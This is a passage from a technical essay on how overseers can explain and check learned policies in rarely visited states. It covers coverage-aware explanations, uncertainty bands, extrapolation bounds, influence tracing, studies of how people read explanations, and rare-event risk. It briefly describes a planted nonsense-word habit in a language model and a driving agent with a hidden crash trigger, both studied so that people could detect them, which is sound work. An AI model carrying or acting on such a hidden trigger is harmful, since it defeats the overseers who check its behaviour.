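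If the hypothesis is right, features will tend to be hardest to read where training varied least, which includes many of the situations an overseer worries about. A feature's name can also be wrong outside the states that suggested it. The CoinRun network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised its estimate of success from 95% to 98%. The shape was next to a wall, where the coin always is in ordinary levels. In those levels, a feature that detects yellowish curves beside walls would look the same as one that detects coins, so "coin" would seem a good name for either.

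## Explanations that report how much data lies behind them

A *coverage-aware explanation* also reports how much data lies behind it at the state in question. Suppose the shop uses the EBM stock curve from the earlier comparison, which stays flat at −15 beyond 35 units, where its record ends. For a manager with 90 units on the shelf, a developer could add any of these notes, from the weakest to the strongest:

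1. A count: "no evenings above 35 units".
2. A confidence band: "−15, give or take 1".
3. Bounds: "between −70 and −15, if the slope stays between −1 and 0".
4. A refusal: "no explanation above 35 units".
5. Training cases: "this value comes from two evenings, listed here".

The stronger notes contain larger claims, so they can be wrong in more ways. The band is the most misleading of the five because the correct contribution is −70.

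### Counts and shading

A count beside the curve can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the curve itself. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, trained an EBM to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its heart-rate curve was flat across the normal range, 38 to 125 beats per minute, and added 0.22 to the risk score there, but the dataset had no heart rates in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because it was normal, and whoever prepared the data had entered it as zero. The curve added −0.04 to these patients' risk scores.

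The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a patient with a recorded heart rate of 70 would get odds of death about 30% higher than an identical patient with no recorded rate. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the gap. For another feature, the researchers plotted patient density along with the curve. The same plot for heart rate would have been empty across the normal range.

Like the shading on the supply-chain plots, a density plot for one feature doesn't reveal unfamiliar combinations of feature values. It also doesn't show how wrong the curve might be.

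### Confidence bands

A band shows a range around the curve. The usual way to make one is *bagging*, in which a program draws many random samples from the record, allowing repeats, fits a curve to each, and plots the average and the spread. The spread estimates how much the curve would change if someone collected new data and trained again.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, calculate the band from a formula instead. Their method keeps a running average of the trees, not a sum:

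new curve = (b − 1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree

Here b is the round number and λ is the learning rate. Each tree fits the remaining error, so with ideal trees the curve f settles where f = λ(y − f), or f = λy/(1 + λ), where y is the true signal. When λ is 1, f settles at half of y, and the program doubles the result. Another version avoids this rescaling by ignoring a feature's earlier trees when it fits that feature's next tree.

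After enough rounds, the curve's value at any point is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + …, with weights the program can compute. If the outcomes contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the value has a standard deviation of

σ × √(r₁² + r₂² + …)

and a 95% band extends 1.96 times as far on each side. Suppose σ is 4. Where the value is a plain average of 100 evenings, the band is ±0.8. Where it averages only four evenings, the band is ±3.9.

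Fang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated cases. Bands from 250 resamples of an ordinary EBM should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so 29% of the time with five features and 51% with twenty. The new bands contained it within half a percentage point of 95% of the time in both settings, and were five to seven times as wide. The ordinary EBM still had smaller prediction errors, so an accurate model can have bands that are far too narrow.

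### When every resampled curve shares a default

Neither kind of band helps at 90 units. The shop's record has only two evenings at each level from 31 to 35, and a resample has about a 13.5% chance of missing both evenings at 35 units. If each resampled curve has a separate step for every stock level in its sample, about 86% of the curves end at −15, 12% at −14 and 2% higher. Every curve stays flat beyond its last step, so at 90 units 98% of them lie between −15 and −14.

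The resampled curves agree because they share a convention, as with the cut-offs in the paint example. A narrow band reflects knowledge only where the curves could have disagreed.

The formula has the same weakness. Its weights depend on which training cases share a leaf with the state. As in a forest, those cases stay the same beyond the last cut-off, so the band is exactly as wide at 90 units as at 35. Fang and colleagues don't claim that it widens there. Their theory assumes that the density of data stays above some positive minimum throughout the region it covers. It also assumes that cases are independent, but a policy's visits are not.

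Wang, He and Hahn (2022), in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, describe the problem in BART, a Bayesian method that averages over many possible sets of trees. Standard programs never place a cut-off beyond the training range, so they "dramatically understate the uncertainty" there. For any state outside the range of the data in its leaf, Wang, He and Hahn replace the leaf's constant with a *Gaussian process*, a model in which nearby points have similar values and distant points are nearly unrelated. The uncertainty band then widens with distance from the data, and in simulations it contained the right value almost as often as intended.

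The band eventually stops widening far from the data. There, the extra variance in each tree equals the variance of the recorded outcomes divided by the number of trees, so the total over all the trees is roughly the variance of the outcomes. If the shop's recorded contributions have a standard deviation of 6, the band levels off at about 12 on each side of −15. This represents the uncertainty better than ±1 does, but it still excludes −70.

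### Uncertainty about the action, not the policy

A deterministic readable policy always gives the same output for the same input, so a band around its curve must describe something other than uncertainty about that output. With 20 units on the way, the shop will order exactly 5 tonight, though a manager who sees "−15, give or take 1" might expect between 4 and 6.

An uncertainty band around the policy's output may describe how other policies would behave after the same kind of training, or it may describe uncertainty about the best action. For the first kind, Fang and colleagues widen their intervals by a factor of √2 when comparing a fitted model with one trained on fresh data, because both models contain sampling error. The two kinds of band can differ greatly. Every retrained tree-based policy might order 5 units at 90 although the best order is zero. In another state, retrained policies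 might order anything from 10 to 30 because the choice hardly affects profit. The developer should label the band with the kind of uncertainty it describes and print the policy's actual output as a single number.

### Bounds on what the function could be

Outside the data, an uncertainty band computed by resampling depends on how the model extrapolates. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) instead assume explicitly that the function never rises or falls more steeply outside the data than it does somewhere within it.

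Suppose the data for one feature end at 60, where f(60) = 12, and the observed slopes range from −0.5 to 0.2. With slopes in that range, f can fall by at most 0.5 × 20 = 10 and rise by at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 over the next 20 units, so f(80) lies between 2 and 16. The method calculates such limits from every data point and keeps the tightest. With one feature and no gaps, the tightest come from the edge of the data.

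Under this assumption, the midpoint, 9, is the single guess with the smallest worst-case error. The method can limit curvature instead of slope. If the slope at 60 is −0.1 and the observed second derivatives range from −0.01 to 0.005, f(80) lies between 8 and 11. This interval is narrower because the assumption is different, and there are no data beyond 60 to show which assumption is right.

With several features, the bounds use slopes in every direction. If the function doesn't depend on a feature, a state can be far from the visited states in that feature without widening the bounds. Simple distance to the nearest visited state would make such a state look risky.

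Pfister and Bühlmann turn the width of the bounds into an *extrapolation score*:

S(x) = (upper bound − lower bound) / standard deviation of the noise

The noise is the variation in outcomes that the function does not explain. At a score of 0, the data and the assumption together determine the function's value. At 1, the uncertainty from extrapolating is as large as the noise. Above 1, they advise caution. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 7, the score at 80, where the bounds are 14 apart, is 14/7 = 2. The score passes 1 at 70, where the bounds are 7 apart.

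In their simulations, half of the test points lay outside the data. When they sorted the points by distance from the nearest data, errors rose sharply after the first half, but when they sorted by the score, errors stayed low for about three quarters of the points. However, they had chosen the simulated functions to satisfy the assumption.

The researchers ran a harder test on two real datasets. In one, the task was to predict the weight of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown. In the other, it was to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements. They hid one range of sizes at a time and checked whether intervals meant to cover 80% of the hidden outcomes did so. Standard intervals covered less than 80% in some of the hidden ranges. Intervals adjusted with the bounds avoided this but were often wider than necessary.

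An overseer could do the same with the shop by hiding all evenings above 25 units and calculating bounds from the rest. If the bounds contain the hidden values, the assumption held from 25 to 35 units. It could still fail between 35 and 90, and Pfister and Bühlmann themselves say it cannot be checked.

The assumption fails most dangerously when the recorded data contain no instance of the problem. The earlier example asked how many delivered units won't fit on the shelf. With 20 units on the way, the answer is zero on every recorded evening, at every stock level up to 35, so the only observed slope is zero. Both bounds at a stock level of 90 are then zero, although 10 units won't fit. Thresholds such as full shelves, burst pipes and stalled engines all produce slopes that never appear in ordinary operation.

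Bounds can still help check a readable policy. In the first example, the range at 80 is from 2 to 16. If the policy's curve gives 25 there, it must be steeper somewhere beyond the data than anywhere within it, and a reader can ask the developer what justifies that.

### Refusing to explain

*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that estimates how well a new policy would do from records of decisions made under another one. It averages the outcomes of similar recorded cases. Sometimes the estimate depends heavily on a recorded step leading to a state where the new policy would take an action that nobody took in similar recorded states. The program then reports, without expert review, that the policy cannot be evaluated.

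They tried this on a simulator of tumour growth, with a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops. With plenty of data, the estimate was within 1% of the true value, and the program did not flag it. With less data, the estimate was off by 38%, and the program correctly flagged it.

An explanation tool could follow a similar rule and refuse when there are no visits within a set distance of the state. If that distance is large, the tool will hardly ever refuse. What the tool withholds matters more than the distance. At 90 units the policy will still order 5, and the reader can know that exactly. If the developer cuts the curve off at 35, the reader loses the one reliable piece of information about that state. It makes more sense to show the policy's output but give no reason for it and no assurance that it is good.

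### Pointing to the training cases

An expert who sees the cases themselves can judge the evidence as well as its amount. Gottesman and colleagues measure the influence of each recorded step by removing it and recalculating the policy's estimated value. They show experts every step whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5%.

The researchers applied this method to intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using 6,863 recorded steps from 346 hospital records. The policy under evaluation recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar situations. Six steps exceeded the influence threshold. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply and nobody gave any treatment. An intensive care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable in the surrounding hours, and concluded that the reading was probably an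 error or a brief, harmless dip. For another step, the doctor suspected a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the entries, neither step was still influential.

These cases influence the policy's overall score. A single recommendation is based on the 50 similar situations, which a program could list. The two lists can differ a lot. In a simple navigation example, steps with few neighbours usually had high influence on the score, but steps in a sparse region that led to no reward had almost none. An overseer who sees no flagged cases therefore can't conclude that every region has enough data.

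Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trace individual decisions to training experiences. Their simulated car chooses actions from a table of learned values, and they logged every update to that table during training. They can replay the log without a particular experience and get exactly the table that the remaining updates would produce. In one state, the trained car steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead. Accelerating straight ahead in the same state had taken it off the road in training episode 435. The learned value of steering left and braking was 6.14 points higher than that of accelerating, but when the log is replayed without that experience, accelerating is 1.49 points higher.

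The researchers trained versions of the car without its bad experiences, or without the penalties for them, and examined 47 decisions, each from shortly before one of these versions failed. In 25 of them, altering a single bad experience changed the trained car's choice. An overseer would want to know this because one accident may be enough evidence against driving off the road but is weak evidence for most other rules. The search covered only bad experiences in or near the state, but removing ordinary experiences also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions where the researchers could test this. The replay also keeps the rest of the log fixed, whereas a car that never had the accident would have explored differently afterwards.

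That last problem affects every method of this kind. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traces a neural policy's actions to records in the most recent batch of training data, and notes that each record also influences which data the program collects later. *RL-IF* (2026) criticizes existing methods for covering only one round of training and proposes measuring influence over several.

For large networks, the list of cases may be wrong. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small language model's planted habit of answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the responses that had earned a bonus for the habit reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect, so the habit had identifiable causes. Standard attribution methods appeared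 to find them at four to five times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their updates, with no reference to the habit, did as well or better in two of three runs. Among the steps in which the model learned anything, no method did appreciably better than chance, so the methods had mostly identified when the model was learning.

### Correcting a curve by hand

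When a region has too little data, experts can supply the missing part. Chen and colleagues redrew the heart-rate curve as a flat line from 38 to 125, at about the level the model had learned for the patients recorded as zero. They assumed that the missing heart rates were spread evenly over that range. The correction is well founded, because most of those patients probably had normal heart rates, and it moves their evidence from zero to the normal range.

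Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) made a more debatable correction in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground when an earthquake liquefies wet soil. They trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. In its curves, groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface lowered the predicted chance of spreading, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and only two of those had spread.

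For groundwater depth and shaking strength, the researchers fitted a smooth S-shaped curve through the parts of the original curves they trusted. For distance to the nearest river, they drew a step by hand. They also replaced the parts of three pairwise terms that differed most from the new curves.

| On the test sites | Original EBM | Corrected EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
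| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

Site 2639 is 90 metres from a river and shook hard, but its ground did not spread. The original model classified it correctly, mainly because it gave a score of −3.7 to being near a river under strong shaking. The corrected model gives that combination +3.2 and gets the site wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the corrected reasoning still deserves more trust, because the original model was probably right for the wrong reason. The ground could have stayed in place because of something the model has no data on, such as soil type.

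This is a reasonable argument for using the model in another city, where shallow groundwater may not coincide with the same soil, but it is weaker for Christchurch. If the 21 sites were independent and spread at the overall rate of 42%, the chance of two or fewer spreading would be about 1 in 700. Neighbouring sites share soil, so the true chance is higher, but the pattern may well be real. The correction removed the rule because nobody could explain it, even though it worked locally.

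Once the new curve is in the model, it looks just like a curve learned from data. A later reader may see the predicted risk rise smoothly as groundwater gets shallower and conclude that data from thousands of sites confirmed the physics, when experts added that pattern themselves. Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that edited plots can look more reasonable and gain experts' trust, but experts who trust a plot because it matches what they already believed haven't learned anything from it. Developers can make this mistake less likely by drawing edited stretches in a different colour, keeping the original curve visible, and recording who made the change and why. If the edited model is a policy, the overseer should also test the new actions, since the old test results no longer apply.

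### Explaining only the common states

There is also a case for leaving rare states out. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. They calculate the risk of every action in every state from a model of the environment, sort the states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, and describe the result with a hierarchy of decision trees. For a three-lane motorway, the shield is a table of size 232,216. The top tree has 57 nodes, and the trees below it average about 45.

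As future work, they propose explanations for the states that the trained policy visits frequently. They argue that a trained policy rarely operates over the whole state space, so focusing on common states will show the safety-relevant aspects of its behaviour more clearly.

The shop's rule for ordinary evenings, 60 units minus the stock and yesterday's order, is easy to remember and correct on nearly every evening. Adding what happens above 35 units makes the explanation longer and harder to use for daily work.

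For an overseer, though, this filter removes the wrong states. A shield matters most in critical and dangerous states, and a well-trained agent may seldom enter the dangerous ones. The filter would also give up an advantage of Rieder and colleagues' method, which can produce informative explanations in states where a curve learned from visits is close to arbitrary. The method uses a model of the environment, so the quality of its explanations in a state depends on how accurate the model is there, not on how often the agent visited.

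The developer needs visit counts to hide rare states and could use the same counts to mark them. A short explanation of the common states could therefore come with a second list that gives the policy's action in each remaining region, the number of visits, and the severity of a mistake. Sorting that list by severity would put the full shelf near the top, even if it had no visits.

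## How people read explanations of unusual cases

A note that data is sparse helps only if readers notice it and change what they do. Most studies of how people handle unusual cases have used members of the public and simple models. In experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a model's formula were sometimes worse at catching its mistakes than people who could not see it.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

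Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four pre-registered online experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

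One version of the model used fewer features, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions with one exception. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the real price. A fifth group worked without a model.

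The last two apartments were unusual. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million. The model went wrong because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The problem was joint coverage, since these combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms were much more unusual than either number alone.

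People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions than the other three groups with a model. Their average error, converted from the published test statistics, was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller in the first experiment and about 1.0 smaller in the second, which scaled prices down to typical American levels. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst guessers in both experiments, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

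On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who used an eight-feature version with its workings hidden. On average, both groups would have done better if they had copied the model's predictions.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price by about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. This effect is small, but contrary to the usual hope that transparency helps people catch errors. The results for the real apartment were less consistent. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's price, yet their estimates were further from the sale price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one.

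### Guessing first, and a message in red

The table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the model's formula. The differences were calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| Experiment | People compared | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down | 598 | 0.34 |
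| 3. Own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4. No message | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Message about the unusual combination | 403 | 0.00 |

The gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. They then saw each apartment again with their first estimate and the model's prediction, and could revise their answer.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. People who look at an apartment without a formula beside it may be more likely to notice the three bathrooms. The number on the screen may also have influenced participants as they set their final price. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess of the model's prediction. Someone who knew the formula would guess a high number, which could then raise their final price. In the third experiment, it was their own estimate of what the apartment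 was worth.

The fourth experiment removed both kinds of guess, and the gap between people who saw the formula and those who didn't reappeared. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the number on the screen, although that number may have added to it earlier. Half the participants saw a red message asking them to take into account the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, people moved further from the model's price, and the gap fell to zero. This supports the idea that the formula had taken up attention that people needed for the apartment.

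The evidence is weaker for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The message reduced the gap there from 0.35 to 0.16, but that reduction could easily be due to chance.

The message also did more than a typical coverage warning, because it named the two features and asked people to respond. It appeared only for apartments where the researchers knew the model was badly wrong. An automatic warning would also appear in unusual states where the policy works well, and people might learn to ignore it.

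### Defendants younger than the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on cases inside and outside a model's training range. Each of the three tasks had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten cases of each kind. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks had trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26. In the third, people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, and the model had trained on longer ones.

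| Task | Inside the range: people alone | Inside: model alone | Outside: people alone | Outside: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

For young defendants, the models were only slightly better than chance, which left people plenty of room to improve on them. Even so, people assisted by a model did not significantly outperform the model alone in any task.

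In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. The same was true of participants who never saw the predictions, so at least part of the difference must come from which cases the model got wrong rather than from participants spotting its mistakes.

Some participants saw the model's prediction with the features most important to it shown in colour. Others could also change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change. In the two tasks about defendants, people rated the interactive version more useful, but it did not make them more accurate or less likely to agree with wrong predictions. None of these aids showed how much training data a prediction was based on. For example, a participant could change the age to 20 and see the new prediction, but could not see that the model had never trained on anyone that young.

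Two experiments from 2026 study related problems, though neither repeats the apartment task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two best answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% if it was wrong. Seeing the answers did not significantly help them on the items the model got wrong.

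Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, put errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams that an AI system drew for 577 people. More errors made people use the system less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The participants apparently did not treat a failure on an easy case as a sign that the system works in an unexpected way, as an overseer might.

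### Showing what the agent does next

Another approach is to show people the policy in action. For example, with 90 units on the shelf and 20 on the way, the shop's additive policy orders 8. The next evening only 8 units are on the way, so the curve for yesterday's order raises the new order to about 19. If sales stay at 20 a day, the orders keep alternating like this, and the stock takes about eight days to fall below 35. A manager could work this out from the curves, but a recording would show it immediately.

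Ordinary recordings rarely include a full shelf, however. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, create recordings from unusual states as follows:

1. Run the trained agent and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy, designed to explore, take over for a fixed number of steps.
3. Return control to the trained agent.
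4. Show people what the agent does from there.

In the shop, the exploring policy could fill the shelf by ordering too much for several days. Reaching a state this way ensures that the environment can produce it, whereas a developer who places an agent directly in a chosen state might choose an impossible one. The method can't show anything the simulator leaves out, such as a burst pipe.

Participants in a test of the method watched ten videos and answered ten questions about an agent in a small grid world with four connected rooms. The agent usually started in one room. One group saw ordinary runs. A second group saw runs that included "critical" moments, when the agent strongly favoured one action. A third group saw the agent after the exploring policy had moved it.

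In the first task, participants chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do from an unfamiliar room. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Videos shown | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 4% | 63% |
| Critical moments | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from explored states | 36% | 69% |

The improvement on the first task was statistically significant, although each group had only ten people. The second task had 17 to 21 people per group, and its differences were not significant.

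People who had watched ordinary runs did worse on the first task than the 33% expected from random guessing, so the runs had misled them badly. The agent usually failed from the unfamiliar room, but one of the wrong answers was a video of a policy that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. The new videos corrected that impression, but people who watched them still did little better than guessing, even though the videos included the unfamiliar room.

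The second task was easier than it looks, because each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%.

### Searching for revealing starting points

People can watch only a few videos, so someone has to choose which ones. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose starting states. The algorithm begins with ten random starts, runs the policy from each, and scores the resulting runs. It then makes new starts by combining or slightly changing existing ones, keeps the ten with the best scores, and repeats this 40 times.

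Each run's score is

F = G + smallest distance from (L, C) to the same pair for another run

G measures how far the run's path is from the most similar other path. L is the share of possible positions the run visits, and C is the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took. Suppose one run has L = 0.10 and C = 0.90, and the run closest to it on these two measures has L = 0.15 and C = 0.60. The distance between them is √(0.05² + 0.30²), or about 0.30, mostly because of the difference in C. The researchers want to find runs in which the policy hesitates, but a run scores as highly for unusual confidence as for unusual hesitation.

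The search uncovered behaviour that normal testing missed. One test compared policies for a simulated robot arm trained for 100,000, 3 million or 5 million steps. More training slightly improved returns from the usual starting position, but it made returns more variable and lowered the typical return from the starts the search found. Random starts did not reveal this difference. The researchers suggest that the longer-trained policies had become too specialised in the training set-up.

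The search ignores reward, so it can select an odd but harmless run and miss a disastrous one whose path looks ordinary. A search for failures would use a different score. The researchers also haven't shown that the selected runs help people. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, scores runs by formula instead of asking human evaluators. Frost's participants also watched varied runs but did little better than chance, so variety alone may not be enough.

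### Looking for the trigger

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people choose which behaviour to watch. Users pick conditions from menus, such as the lane a car starts in, the lane it ends in, and whether it stays behind another car. The program then finds matching clips in a library of recordings.

They tested it with a driving agent that had a deliberate fault. It drove normally until it was in the second lane and just above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the trigger. Eight used the query tool, and five watched clips that another program had selected as important.

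All 13 participants first watched two clips of the fault and suggested possible causes, then used their tool to check those causes. Four of the eight people with the query tool identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five without it. If the tools were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of the query tool would occur in about a third of such experiments.

How people searched is more informative than their scores. Six of the eight query users revised their first idea, and four of those six improved their score. One participant searched for clips with the car in the second lane and above another car, then dropped the lane condition, as an engineer would to separate two possible causes. In the other group, three people replaced the correct explanation with a vaguer one, and some complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to rule out an idea.

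The participants had two advantages that an overseer may lack. They knew that a trigger existed, and the menus contained the conditions that defined it. The tool also finds only recorded behaviour. If the agent has never been in the second lane above another car, a query for that situation will return nothing, but this isn't evidence that the agent would behave well there. Combining the tool with the method of Frost and colleagues would put more unusual states in the library.

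### Teaching with wrong examples

Teachers sometimes ask students to find and correct a mistake in a worked answer. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested this method with two simulated robots. One delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could use a skateboard to save energy. Participants watched the robots take their best routes and then practised on new maps. A control group only predicted the route, a second group also explained their answers, and a third saw a wrong route, based on mistakes people had made in earlier studies, and had to explain and correct it.

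The study had 39 participants, and 30 returned for another test a day or so later. The results did not support any of its six hypotheses. Average scores rose slightly between the two tests in the groups that explained their answers or corrected mistakes, and fell in the control group. Narayan sees this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were far from statistically significant.

Participants who reasoned about the costs and rewards behind the robot's choices generally did better than those who copied earlier routes. This makes sense because the robots always took the best route, so anyone who understood the goal could work out what they would do on a new map. Reasoning from a goal is riskier with a learned policy in a state it rarely visited in training. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent in training could reasonably conclude that its goal was to reach the coin, and would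 then mispredict its behaviour when the coin was moved.

### From apartment prices to overseers

These experiments give overseers good reason to treat predicting an output and judging it as separate skills. The people who best understood the short formula were no better at noticing when its answer was absurd. Training may help, but an expert reading 99 curves has far more to take in than someone reading a formula with two features.

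The formula helped the researchers themselves, who saw from the $350,000 coefficient that extra bathrooms would inflate the price and chose the unusual apartments accordingly. An overseer reviewing a policy before launch similarly has time to look for weaknesses. An operator who has to respond to one strange state is more like the participants. The same curves could therefore help the reviewer and distract the operator. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

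Asking people to guess first may be harder to apply in rarely visited states. Most adults have some idea of what an extra bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, but a wind-farm operator facing a price lower than any on record may have no independent estimate. People also have to guess before they become familiar with the model. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the short formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction, even though they had not yet seen that prediction. An overseer who knows a policy well may make the same mistake and guess too close to the policy's output.

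The effects will probably differ in size for someone overseeing a learned policy. Participants in the apartment experiments earned between $1 and $2.50 and had nothing else at stake, and a bad estimate did not change the next apartment. An overseer has more training and stronger reasons to be careful, but a bad order changes the next day's stock. Unusual cases were also common in the experiments, making up two of the twelve test apartments in each of the first three. An operator may see thousands of ordinary states before a strange one, which could make the strange one easier to miss.

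## Predicting what a policy will do in rare events

Someone who avoids all of these mistakes still learns only what the policy does in a given state. An overseer usually wants to know how likely a harm is, which also depends on how often the state occurs and what the action leads to.

### Three factors in one risk

For one evening in the shop, or one time step of any policy, the chance of a harm is

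sum over all states s and actions a of d(s) × π(a | s) × h(s, a)

Here d(s) is the probability of being in state *s* once the policy is in use, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in that state, and h(s, a) is the probability that the harm then follows. Of these three factors, reading the policy gives only π(a | s).

Suppose the overseer worries that an order will arrive when the shelf has no room. Tonight there are 90 units on the shelf and 20 on the way, and the additive policy orders 8. Tomorrow's delivery fills the shelf to its limit of 100, so the 8 units will fit on the following morning only if the shop sells at least 8 tomorrow. If daily sales follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the shop will sell fewer than 8 about once in 1,000 days.

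| Situation | Chance of this state, per evening | Probability of ordering 8 | Chance that the order doesn't fit | Risk per evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the simulator | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Supplier makes more mistakes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Same, but roadworks have stopped all sales in half of these cases | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 1 in 2 | About 1 in 2,000 |

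The risk differs 50,000-fold between the first and last rows, although the policy and its curves are the same. The policy affects the first factor because its earlier orders help determine tonight's stock, but working out that effect from the curves requires a model of sales and deliveries.

Reading the explanation is most useful when it shows that the middle factor is zero. If the stock curve had kept falling in a straight line past 35 units, the policy would order nothing at 90 units. Tonight's order would then always fit, whatever the supplier and the customers did, and the overseer could ignore the other two factors.

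### What failure-free tests can rule out

Testing measures all three factors together, but it takes many runs to put a low limit on the rate of a rare harm. If a policy fails in a share *p* of episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, when there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so the shop would need 3 million failure-free episodes to lower it to 1 in a million. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

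The limit applies only under the conditions of the test. In the simulator, 3,000 episodes of sixty days contain 180,000 evenings, and only about two of those would have 90 units on the shelf and 20 on the way. If the real supplier makes more mistakes than the simulated one, that state matters more, and the tests have barely covered it.

Testing the factors separately can save a lot of work. Suppose delivery records show that a full shelf occurs in 1 episode in 1,000. The developer could start 3,000 episodes with a full shelf, and if none failed, the failure rate in such episodes would be below about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper limit of about 1 in a million for failures that begin with a full shelf. This works only if the estimate of how often full shelves occur is reliable and the test episodes resemble real ones. For example, if half of all real full shelves occur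 during roadworks, half of the test episodes should include roadworks.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Instead of waiting for a failure to occur by chance, a developer can train a second program to cause one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let the second program choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the behaviour of other pilots. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The reward has three parts:

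1. At each step, the program receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance *x* in state *s*.
2. If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
3. If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to how far the run was from a failure.

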